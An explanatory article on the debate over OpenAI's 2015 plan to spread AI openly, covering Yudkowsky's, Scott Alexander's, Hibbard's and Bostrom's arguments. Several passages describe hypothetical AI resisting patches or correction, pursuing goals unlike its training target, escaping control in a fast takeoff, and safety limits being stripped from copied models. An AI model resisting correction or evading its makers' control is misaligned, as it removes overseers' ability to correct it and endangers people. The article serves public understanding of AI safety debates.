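# Yudkowsky's objection to OpenAI's plan for open AI, and what became of the plan

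## What OpenAI promised in December 2015

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit research group. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 and said they wanted to spread advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as widely as they safely could, so that no one company or person would control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how to build a superhuman AI that anyone could control, and that until somebody did, it hardly mattered how many people had one. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that has long worked on this problem. Within a week of the launch, Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes under that pen name, made a related argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex.

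The dispute was about machines that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would have roughly the full range of human mental abilities. OpenAI's later charter, quoted in EncycloReader, defines AGI in more economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A superintelligence would outperform humanity at nearly every mental task.

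Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. This is harder than it sounds, because a computer does what its program makes it do, which may not be what the programmers meant. The control problem is how to keep an AI usable and correctable when it is more capable than its makers. Programmers routinely correct ordinary software. When Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, as Slate Star Codex points out, Google patches the program. But a system cleverer than its makers might work out that a patch would remove its goal, and might be able to prevent the patch. Alignment would solve much of the control problem, since an AI that pursued what its makers intended would have little reason to resist them.

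### The setting

By 2014 these worries had reached wealthy people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* that year, and much of the later argument starts from that book. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI humankind's "biggest existential threat" and likened the push for general AI to "summoning the demon". Both remarks are in gotcha!'s *The AI mind merge vision that Silicon Valley won’t give up*.

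Also in 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that was trying to build AGI. In *Complaint*, the document that opened his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk (2024) says he heard of the plan at the end of 2013 and tried to stop the sale but failed. He says he then held a series of dinners on how to counter Google and raised the matter with President Obama in 2015. The account is meant to show that his co-founders deceived him, but what he wrote at the time also clearly shows his fear of Google. In February 2016 he told two of those co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

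In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers and others to Puerto Rico for a conference on where AI was heading. An open letter that followed called for research into making AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. By the end of the year he was also co-chairman of OpenAI, a laboratory that meant to build AI.

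### The launch

OpenAI's lawyer filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. It set up a non-profit corporation with no shareholders and barred any private person from taking its income. Three days later, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in a short post (OpenAI, 2015). Sutskever, who came from Google, was research director, and Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The co-chairs were Musk and Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. The other founding members were seven engineers and scientists, including Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.

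AGI did not look close. The launch coincided with the field's main technical conference, in Montreal. An MIT Technology Review reporter spent a week there and came away thinking that even a toddler's level of intelligence would take much more than current methods (*A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). The founders wrote that AI had "impressive but narrow capabilities" and that nobody could easily predict when it would reach the human level.

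The announcement listed nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, who together had "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, Musk told them to name a much larger sum "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever the others did not give. By OpenAI's count, the non-profit went on to raise less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, far less than its publicity suggested. Musk puts his own gifts at more than $44 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) treated the whole billion as Musk's personal pledge, "never satisfied", although the announcement had credited it to nine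 donors.

### The wording of the aim

The founders wanted to "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any "need to generate financial return". Critics focused on a sentence in the next paragraph of the announcement, which said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and available to people as broadly and evenly as possible. Copies of the announcement differ in how that sentence ends.

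Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the full text of the announcement on the Future of Life Institute's website on launch day. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, copied the same words to his blog shortly before midnight, and MIT Technology Review quoted them from OpenAI's website the next day. These three copies leave little doubt that "safely" was in the original. On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", with no note of an edit. OpenAI may have removed the word early, because Alexander quoted the aim without it that same week, though he may only have been shortening the sentence.

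The word "safely" was the only limit in the sentence. The founders committed to spreading AI up to the point where spreading it became dangerous, but they did not tell the public who would judge where that point lay. But three weeks before the launch, Altman had proposed in an email that dangerous technology should need the board's consent before release. OpenAI (2024) later published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

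### The interview with Steven Levy

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the technology journalist Steven Levy when they launched OpenAI, and Slate Star Codex reproduces long passages of the conversation. Musk described two schools of thought, one favoring a small number of AIs and the other many. "We think probably many is good," he said. Altman wanted AI that would empower individuals and be free to use, rather than one system "a million times more powerful than any human". He thought a non-profit could pursue that goal, whereas a company like Google had shareholders to enrich.

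Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said the work would be open source: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." People who adapted it would not have to share their own versions.

Then Levy asked about Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films. If he used OpenAI's technology, would OpenAI not be empowering him? Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated "quite a bit". Altman answered with a comparison. Most humans are good, and together they contain the bad ones; in the same way, he thought it far more likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". The case he feared was a single AI vastly stronger than everything else. If that one went "off the rails", or if Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it. (Alexander's reply was that a Dr.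 Evil with any usable control over a superintelligence would be a cause for relief.)

### The openness premise

These answers assume the openness premise, the general claim that advanced AI is safest when many people have it rather than a single group. The founders never set it out as a formal argument. As reconstructed from what they said and wrote, it rests on four claims.

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one group decides. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he went on, it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The announcement has the same assumption in it. The founders said they could not predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and began their next sentence with "When it does".

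2. The main danger is that few people will hold it. Musk wrote in 2016 that the wise course was to make sure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI. The founders did know of other dangers. They wrote that AI could do great damage if "built or used incorrectly", and a fault in the building is a different matter from a bad owner. But the remedy they offered in public was mostly a remedy for bad owners.

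3. Many AIs of similar strength will restrain a bad one. This is the answer to the Dr. Evil question, and it carries most of the weight. It borrows from human society, where the law-abiding can contain a criminal partly because no criminal is a million times stronger than his neighbours. It therefore needs the AIs to stay roughly level with one another. It also needs defence to be about as easy as attack, and it needs most of the AIs to do what their mostly decent owners want.

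4. Openness will produce that spread. If a laboratory gives away what it learns, others can build the same thing, and no one gets far ahead.

The last of these looked more plausible in 2015 than it did soon afterwards. Publishing an idea puts AI in many hands only if ideas are the main thing people lack, because a published method is worth much less to a reader who cannot afford the machines to run it. Sutskever thought ideas were the main shortage, and wrote to Musk in February 2016 that "we lack key ideas" and that big clusters of computers, though well worth having, "play a less important role". By early 2017, according to OpenAI, the founders had concluded that AGI would need computing power costing billions of dollars a year.

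Altman's fear of an AI going "off the rails" shows that he had also considered an AI that fails without anyone misusing it. His protection was the same in both cases, many other AIs to push back. That works only if those AIs are under control, and the control problem applies to each of them as much as to the one that has gone wrong.

### What "open" could mean

People have since used "open" to mean at least five things, and the founders promised some of them much more clearly than others.

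- Published research: anyone may read the papers and learn the methods. The announcement was fairly definite here. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish, whether as "papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. When it applied for tax exemption in 2016, as ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* recounts, OpenAI told the US tax authority that regular sharing of its research was "central to the mission".

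- Published code: anyone may take the software and change it. The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the state of California, commits the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In the tax application OpenAI promised to release software under open-source licences, while keeping ownership of its intellectual property.

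- Open weights: anyone may download the trained model itself. Weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it, given enough hardware. Code alone leaves the reader to pay for the training. Neither the announcement nor the certificate mentions weights. Altman's "anything the group develops" would cover them.

- Access to a product: the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it, free or for a fee. The founders promised no such thing in 2015, and OpenAI told the tax authority that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products".

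- A share in the benefits: people gain from what AI makes possible, whether or not they ever hold or use one. OpenAI moved towards this meaning quickly. Fortune (2026) found that in its tax filings for 2016 and 2017 OpenAI wanted AI's "benefits" to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", where the announcement had spoken of distributing AI itself. In private, Sutskever was explaining the "open" in the name in the same way.

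The openness premise depends on the release of code and weights more than on anything else on this list. Many AIs can restrain a bad one only if different people control them, and a company that only sells access can cut off every customer. The benefits of AI can be shared even if it has a single owner, which is the situation the founders said they feared. Published research helps competitors catch up, but only those who can afford to train a model themselves.

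Nearly every written promise was qualified. OpenAI would encourage publication without requiring it, would open its technology "when applicable", and would spread AI as widely as it "safely" could. Altman's spoken version had no qualifications, and the press reported something close to it. On launch day, Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

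## Yudkowsky's objection and when he made it

Yudkowsky seems to have published nothing about OpenAI when it launched in December 2015 or in early 2016. His objection is known from things he wrote or said between 2017 and 2025, though he says he held it from the start. In February 2023 he told the hosts of Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, that the launch had shown him in 2015 how humanity would handle AI, and that he had cried over it late at night. He said he had not been so blunt before because he thought people would not have understood him until AI became visibly powerful.

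That memory is more than seven years old, but some evidence from the time supports it. Six days after the launch, Alexander argued against OpenAI's plan on Slate Star Codex, using Yudkowsky's worry about a hard takeoff (a jump from weak to superhuman AI too quick for people to respond to). Around the start of March 2016, judging by the notice in MIRI's *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016), the science writer John Horgan published an interview titled *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky imagined a secluded research project on an island, where people could work on AGI without their publications "automatically moving us closer to the end of the world". He did not mention OpenAI in that answer, but someone who thought this about publishing AGI research is unlikely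 to have liked a new laboratory that planned to publish its own.

Yudkowsky's earliest datable explicit criticism is from November 2017. An AI researcher had asked him what a good AGI project would look like, and he replied in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* that as of December 2015 Musk "apparently wanted to open-source superhumanly capable AI". He also accused Musk of having started "an openness fad and an arms race". He published the document only on 30 May 2022. Most people probably first saw the charge in 2021, when he tweeted that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that everything else its founders had done in their lives was a rounding error by comparison.

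### MIRI's welcome

In public, MIRI was friendly. Nate Soares, who ran it at the time, wrote on launch day that he had been talking with Altman and Brockman as they put their team together, and that he looked forward to working with them. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) he called himself "excited to see OpenAI joining the space". He was optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research", which is work on making AI more powerful. (He also quoted the founders' aim with the word "safely" in it, so a fourth early copy has the word.)

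In November 2021, Soares struck out the sentence about his optimism and added a note calling it "potentially misleading". As far as he could recall, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", and he had written only from the optimism. He had also phrased the sentence badly, so readers could think he hoped for plenty of both capabilities work and alignment research. He meant that OpenAI would mainly do capabilities work and that he hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research as well.

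A correction made six years later is not strong evidence of what anyone thought in 2015, and this one concerns Soares's feelings, not Yudkowsky's. Still, it makes the welcome a poor guide to what people at MIRI thought. MIRI was running a fundraiser and had strong reasons to stay on good terms with a richer laboratory whose research it hoped to influence.

### Control before possession

Who holds a superhuman AI matters only if the holder can control it. On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky complained that people kept asking what would happen if terrorists got AI first, when "it doesn't matter who gets it first". An uncontrolled superintelligence gives its owner no power, so there is no power to share fairly.

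The problem Yudkowsky meant was more basic than teaching a machine the finer points of ethics. His example was having an AI copy a strawberry cell for cell without destroying the world as a side effect. The AI would have to be very capable, because it would need to invent technology that people do not have. Yudkowsky thought no one could get such an AI to do even that one job safely.

His main reason was a comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans for millions of generations by a single test, how many copies of their genes they left. Yet humans did not evolve a desire to spread their genes, and until recently they did not know that genes existed. They evolved desires for food and sex, which in their original environment usually led to children. When that environment changed, people could satisfy the same desires with ice cream and condoms, without having more children. Developers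 train an AI in a similar way, by adjusting it repeatedly until it scores well on some measure. Yudkowsky saw no law requiring such a system to want what the measure was meant to promote. He expected the difference between what it wanted and what its developers intended to show when it met conditions unlike those of its training.

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them, because it could probably get more of whatever it wanted by using the matter and energy they depend on. He compared it to a chess program stronger than any human, which people can predict will win even though they can't predict its next move. He thought people could solve alignment if they had fifty years to fail and try again, as engineers usually do, but they won't get that chance if the first serious failure kills everyone.

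The evolution comparison is good evidence that training for a goal can produce something else. It is weaker evidence that training nearly always will, since developers can test a system, look inside it to some extent and retrain it, none of which was possible in natural selection. In the interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky said that all of MIRI's worry would turn out to have been unnecessary in one conceivable world, where the tricks people develop for controlling weaker AIs carry over "pretty well" to human-level and superhuman ones.

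In an October 2025 interview, Ezra Klein of The New York Times suggested to Yudkowsky that alignment may be coming along more or less by default, since present models mostly do what people ask of them. Their behaviour is real evidence for this, and there was much less of it in 2015. Yudkowsky had already said in 2023 that such behaviour did not reassure him, because ChatGPT was not smart enough "to do anything really wrong". That is consistent with his argument, since he never predicted that weak systems would be catastrophic. But it also means that good behaviour from weak systems cannot count against the argument, which makes it hard to test until the systems are strong.

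### Good AIs against bad ones

If nobody can make an AI that stays under control, Altman's answer about Dr. Evil fails as well. A Bankless host put the same idea to Yudkowsky, asking what the host called a child's question, why not build a lot of good AIs to fight the bad one. "Nobody knows how to create any good AIs at all," Yudkowsky answered. He expected the first very powerful AI to be bad and to kill everybody before anyone worked out how to make a good one.

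On that view, adding more AIs only adds more uncontrolled ones. They might restrain one another, but people would benefit only if some of the AIs had a reason to protect them.

But when he says "before anyone can make a good one", he assumes that the first dangerous AI will quickly pull far ahead of the others. If AIs improve gradually and stay roughly level, their owners might catch a failure in one while the rest are still useful. Imperfect AIs could then do some of the restraining that Altman had in mind, provided they did not all fail in the same way at the same time.

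### Limits that anyone could remove

Yudkowsky had another argument against release, which would apply even if somebody learned to build a controllable AI. He expected the first safe systems to be safe because their makers had held them back. On Bankless he spoke of "limits on the for loops", the instructions that make a computer repeat a step a set number of times. He meant that the makers would limit how much thinking the system did on a task. Anyone who obtained a copy could remove those limits and have a much more powerful system that nobody controlled.

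In the 2017 document, Yudkowsky guessed that a careful project would spend at least a year unable to use its AGI safely for the one thing that mattered, which was to stop everyone else from destroying the world. During that year, a person with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause the disaster at once. He thought even a leak of the main ideas would be dangerous, because someone who had them could perhaps build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. These are guesses, with no calculation behind them, but they explain why he objected to open publication as well as to the release of finished systems.

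Wide release then increases the danger. If, for illustration, each holder of a copy has a 1% chance of removing the limits, and a hundred holders act independently, the chance that at least one removes them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Altman counted the same holders as defenders. His argument holds if the other ninety-nine can undo the damage in time. In Yudkowsky's scenario they cannot, because their copies still have the limits and are therefore weaker.

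This is what he meant by a demon-summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky did not think Musk's comparison of AI to a summoned demon accurate, but he borrowed it on Bankless to attack Musk's remedy. The demon is an AI that nobody controls, an angel would be an aligned one, and the circle is the recipe. Summoning demons is easy and summoning angels is much harder, he said, so it makes no sense to hand out the recipe. (He thought Musk had chosen openness so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite, which is a guess about motives and does not affect the argument.)

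The argument about limits is narrower than the one about control, and more robust in one respect, because it does not depend on alignment being nearly impossible. It assumes only that safety can be removed from a copied system, and that one copy without it can do harm that the others cannot contain. The first assumption is plausible for any model with open weights. The second depends on how powerful the model is, and was plainly false for the AI of 2015.

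### What he wanted instead

Yudkowsky did not ask in 2017 for a halt to AGI work. He described a closed project, and graded such projects on six points:

- Command: the people in charge understand how dangerous AGI is. Anyone who wants "an AGI in every household" fails at the lowest grade. At a better one, the board accepts that the technical staff may have a way to erase the disks in case it ever votes to open-source the AI.
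- Closure: everyone on the project agrees to keep code and important ideas secret, even from colleagues who do not need them.
- Security: the AGI runs in a guarded room with no connection to outside networks, and a major government could not quietly steal it.
- Commitment to the common good: the leaders want to benefit everyone, and put avoiding harm first.
- Alignment: a person who can devise new safety measures leads the technical work and can overrule anybody.
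- Resources: the project is about two years ahead of its competitors, so that it can afford to be slow.

Such a project would build the least powerful AGI able to prevent the next project from destroying the world. On Bankless he gave the half-joking example of an AI that turns everyone else's AI chips into Rubik's cubes.

The founders of OpenAI would have recognised this as what they feared, one group with a decisive lead and a veto over everybody else. Yudkowsky saw the problem too. He wrote that if the people in command were bad, the result could be worse than extinction, and he advised against trying to set up a single world project because it would probably have the wrong masters. But he offered little on how outsiders could tell good masters from bad. He wrote frankly that success on alignment essentially depended on trusting him or Soares. A reader who doubts either man's judgment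 has no other way to check, so it is at least reasonable to prefer many owners.

Yudkowsky wanted developers to be open about what they intended to do, but not about how to build AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later wrote on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares to praise OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan, although they disagreed with it, and to challenge DeepMind and Anthropic to publish theirs.

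### Whether OpenAI started a race

In the 2021 tweet, Yudkowsky also wrote that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation", a charge that has little to do with publishing. He had been more specific in 2017. As he understood it, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been trying to get so far ahead that nobody could easily catch up, until Musk "blew it up".

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) gives the reasoning. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work if it thought it was close to something dangerous. A credible rival takes that freedom away. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skip safety steps to get there first, and seeing the other hurry makes each more nervous. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help new rivals emerge, some of whom might care less about safety.

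Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work had much to do with superintelligence, in which case the harm was distraction. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had just made its biggest grant ever, to OpenAI, worth more than its recent grants to MIRI and three similar groups combined. Both laboratories' work has since mattered a great deal to general AI, so the argument about racing is the one that has to be answered.

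The usual answer is that a race was coming anyway. Google already owned DeepMind, Facebook had a strong laboratory, and general AI would be worth so much that others were bound to join in. On this view, OpenAI at most made the race start sooner. A weaker form of Hoffman's argument still holds, because if alignment takes many years of work, losing a few of them does real harm.

The founders' emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, offer support to both sides. Altman was thinking of a contest before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to get to AGI first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". On launch day, 11 December, he told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day "to try to kill it", and he suggested raising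 salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk told the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned". On 19 February 2016 he put DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years at probably more than 10% and called for "a high sense of urgency". Three days later he wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

These emails suggest that the founders did not want to let a cautious leader take its time, which supports Yudkowsky and Hoffman. But they also show that companies were already competing for researchers. Brockman listed one engineer at Facebook who earned $800,000 a year, and another researcher whom Facebook had verbally offered about $1.25 million. Three weeks before the launch, he wrote that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely". Some of the evidence is second-hand, since Altman was passing on a rumour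 about DeepMind's plans, and competition for staff is not yet a race to build AGI. OpenAI probably did not start the competition, but it gave DeepMind a serious rival sooner than DeepMind would otherwise have had one, as OpenAI's founders intended.

It is harder to say how much was lost. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said his gloom was mainly about the technical problem, not people's failure to coordinate. Even if the social situation were vastly better, he said, "everybody still dies", because somebody else would build an AGI within months or a couple of years. If so, cooperation between a few laboratories would not have been enough to save anyone, and it is odd to blame one launch so heavily for its loss. The two claims are consistent if cooperation would mainly have given people more time, and on Bankless he said that humanity once had more time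 and squandered it. His hopes were modest even in 2017, when he thought that if DeepMind closed its research, tightened its security and put the right people in charge, "it might be possible to save the Earth".

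## Scott Alexander's case against open AI

Yudkowsky was confident that nobody could yet control a superhuman AI, but Alexander's argument does not require that much confidence. In *Should AI Be Open?*, posted on 17 December 2015, he treated openness as a bet on how suddenly AI would become powerful and how hard it would be to control, neither of which anyone knew. If AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, he thought OpenAI's plan made sense. If not, he thought the plan could kill everyone, and he did not think the possible gain was worth that risk.

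### The home-made bomb and Dr. Amoral

The essay on Slate Star Codex begins with an invented history. In the 1920s, rich and educated people foresee the atomic bomb and fear that the first country to build one will rule the world. Uranium is rare, so one country could control the supply. The physicists they sponsor design a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, but any mistake in building it sets it off and destroys half the planet. The sponsors declare that no country can now monopolise the bomb. They send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

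The sponsors in Alexander's story worried about who would own the bomb and forgot about accidents. He thought OpenAI was making the same mistake. But the accident happens in the story because he wrote it that way, so he still had to show that AI is likely to fail in this way and that one failure would be enough to cause a disaster.

Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other doctors. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral means no harm but wants to finish first. Since testing takes years, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. He had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her enough of a lead to do the testing. But if she publishes her findings, Dr. Amoral can download them, run the AI on a large computer and skip the tests. The most careless person with enough hardware then determines how fast everyone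 moves.

Alexander left out the word "safely" when he quoted OpenAI's aim, which makes the founders look more reckless than their announcement did. This does not undo his argument, because he also quoted Altman's unqualified promise to Levy. He ended by hoping that OpenAI had some process for deciding what not to share too quickly.

### Why he feared a sudden jump

Alexander expected that if AI improved gradually, there would be many AIs at about the same level, and time to adjust them until they worked well with people. He feared a hard takeoff, in which an AI might, for example, be as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun.

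Alexander argued first from evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, he wrote, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On a scale of evolutionary work where a cow scores 90 and a modern human 100, he put a chimpanzee at 99, so most of the differences that matter in practice would lie between 99 and 100.

He also thought that human intelligence has rather crude limits that computers don't share, such as the need for the brain to fit through the birth canal. Once researchers understood the basic principles, perhaps well enough to match a cow, they might reach human level just by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many as that.

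The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because human brains changed little between the spear and the bomb. People got from one to the other mostly by accumulating knowledge over many generations, and a clever AI might also need time to learn from the world. The point about adding zeros has held up better. Developers did make much of their progress by building bigger models, although each tenfold increase was very expensive.

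In a hard takeoff, people lose control of AI very soon after it first becomes useful, so giving everyone a copy achieves little. Testing also becomes harder, because good behaviour in a cow-level AI is weak evidence of how a superhuman one, with many more ways to cause trouble, will behave. Alexander thought careful work at the earlier stage might still prevent disaster, but only if Dr. Amoral did not already have the program.

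### Why the gain looked small

Alexander then asked what OpenAI was trying to prevent, and found none of the candidates bad enough.

- One company might dominate AI. Microsoft once dominated personal computing, he answered, and Apple and Google still outcompeted it.
- AI might make the rich richer. But software costs almost nothing to copy, and companies already gave away very complex programs.
- An owner of AI might grow too powerful. Governments break up or regulate such companies.
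- An owner might overpower the government itself. That would take an AI that improved too fast for the government to react, and in a hard takeoff OpenAI's plan fails anyway.
- A company might build such an AI in secret and take over the world. Alexander disliked the idea, but thought rule by Google's Larry Page much better than extinction.

Alexander's answer about overpowering the government is clever, because it turns the founders' worst case into a reason for secrecy, but it leaves out slower ways to gain power. A company could do so over ten years by making itself useful to officials instead of fighting them. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI is so complex that the industry could easily capture its regulators. He was more afraid of AI that learns to persuade people in conversation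 on behalf of whoever pays for it.

The plan puzzled Alexander because Musk, Altman and Thiel took the danger from AI seriously. He hoped they knew something he did not, or had made a simple mistake that they would soon correct. But people in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, and he suspected that OpenAI was "an act of desperation". If he was right, the founders were like a Dr. Good who could not keep up, and they hoped openness would attract enough academics and volunteer programmers to put them ahead. The founders' emails fit this guess fairly well, since they show them bidding against DeepMind for staff on launch day. Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, so a laboratory that wants the best of them has a selfish reason to be open.

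### The bet in numbers

Speed of takeoff and difficulty of control can combine in four ways.

| | Control is hard | Control is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | The first superhuman AI escapes control before anyone can respond. Openness makes it likelier that a careless team builds it. | Whoever has the first AI may overpower everyone else. Alexander thought this a reason not to give Dr. Evil the research. |
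| **Slow takeoff** | Developers have time to notice failures, but careless ones can run any published design. Alexander hardly discussed this case. | Many people own AIs of similar strength. Openness helps to prevent a monopoly, as OpenAI hoped. |

Here is a simplified example of the bet, with invented numbers and without the two mixed cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance of the dangerous world (fast takeoff, hard control), where openness adds 30 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Suppose there is an 80% chance of the mild world (slow takeoff, easy control), where openness takes 30 points off the risk that somebody gains a monopoly on power. Overall, openness adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the probability of extinction and takes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 off the probability of monopoly. Openness is the better choice only if monopoly is more than a quarter as bad as extinction (0.06 / 0.24).

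More generally, let *p* be the chance of the dangerous world, *a* the risk of extinction that openness adds there, and *b* the risk of monopoly that it removes in the mild world. Openness is the better choice if monopoly is more than *pa* / ((1 − *p*)*b*) times as bad as extinction.

Alexander thought monopoly was much less than a quarter as bad as extinction. He also thought *b* was small, because markets and governments would stop most monopolies. If openness removes only 3 percentage points of monopoly risk, monopoly has to be two and a half times as bad as extinction before openness is the better choice. Hibbard mainly disputed *p*. If the dangerous world has a 5% chance, monopoly needs to be only about one nineteenth as bad as extinction, and a person who fears tyranny could reasonably choose openness. Yudkowsky thought control was so hard that *p* is close to 1, in which case hardly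 any monopoly is bad enough to justify openness.

### Replies about the speed of takeoff

Hibbard expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions had. The winner of the race would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so it could not suddenly find a large reserve of unused power. The AI would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time. Finally, he argued that each neuron has more connections in bigger mammal brains, so enlarging a brain may not be as easy as adding a zero to its neuron count. This last point is the weakest, since engineers do not have to copy the layout of a mammal's brain.

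Alexander's answer to Dr. Amoral was that a secret project would need so much hardware that governments could find it and, if the public demanded it, shut it down. This is plausible for a project the size of a power station. Detection would help less if a published design later ran on cheap machines, or if the government owned the project.

Hibbard's picture of the future also differed from OpenAI's. He expected a few large AIs to dominate, because intelligence earns money, which buys more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could watch those few AIs, and asked how anybody would know that Dr. Good was good. Unlike the openness premise, this reason for openness holds even if many AIs cannot restrain a bad one.

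Readers who discussed the launch online that month split over similar questions. One thought that anyone who did not expect a sudden takeoff should probably prefer many weakly superhuman AIs to a single one. Another replied, in effect, that having many AIs does not help if alignment is much harder than general intelligence, because none of the AIs built at about the same time will be safe. Alexander mostly passed over this case, in which takeoff is slow and alignment is hard.

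### Bostrom on openness now and later

Bostrom released his paper in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He thought almost any kind of openness was good in the short term, because ideas and code cost little to share and people would get useful techniques sooner. But he objected to openness in the last stage before superintelligence.

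If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagined a safety measure that takes six months to build once the rest of the AI works. A team with a two-year lead could build it and stay ahead, but a team with a one-month lead probably could not, and the more rivals it has, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the measure. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. This argument improves on the story of the two doctors because it doesn't require anyone to be reckless, since teams that would all prefer to be careful can still end up racing.

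Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would protect people from a bad one. Modern humans once lived in many competing groups, and that did not help the other human species. AIs built from the same published code might also share a flaw, so openness could produce many AIs that fail together.

Openness might even help a small group to win. In a footnote, Bostrom gave a model that he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building an AI takes *k* separate ideas, and a researcher finds each at a rate of *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher has a chance *s* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a given idea and a chance *s*^*k* of finding them all. A group of *n* researchers who share their ideas has a chance *g* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) of finding each idea, so it is (*g*/*s*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

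With made-up values of *ry* = 0.1, ten researchers and five ideas, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher. If everyone publishes and only one idea is still missing, the group is only 6.6 times as likely. In this model, secrecy therefore favours big organisations, while openness gives a small one a chance of finding the last idea. If hardware limits progress instead, openness favours whoever can buy the most computers. Bostrom thought that openness made a monopoly less likely overall, but the model is a reason to be unsure by how much.

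The danger of openness also depends on when it happens. If dangerous AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will have spread by the final stage anyway. A laboratory could therefore start open and close later. Sutskever had suggested this privately in response to Alexander's essay, and Willison (2024) reproduced his reply. Bostrom objected that a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not committed to sharing advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly on advanced AI was one of the main reasons for openness.

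He did favour openness about safety methods, goals and plans. Developers get regular feedback on whether their AI works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders might correct them.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the two versions of the essay

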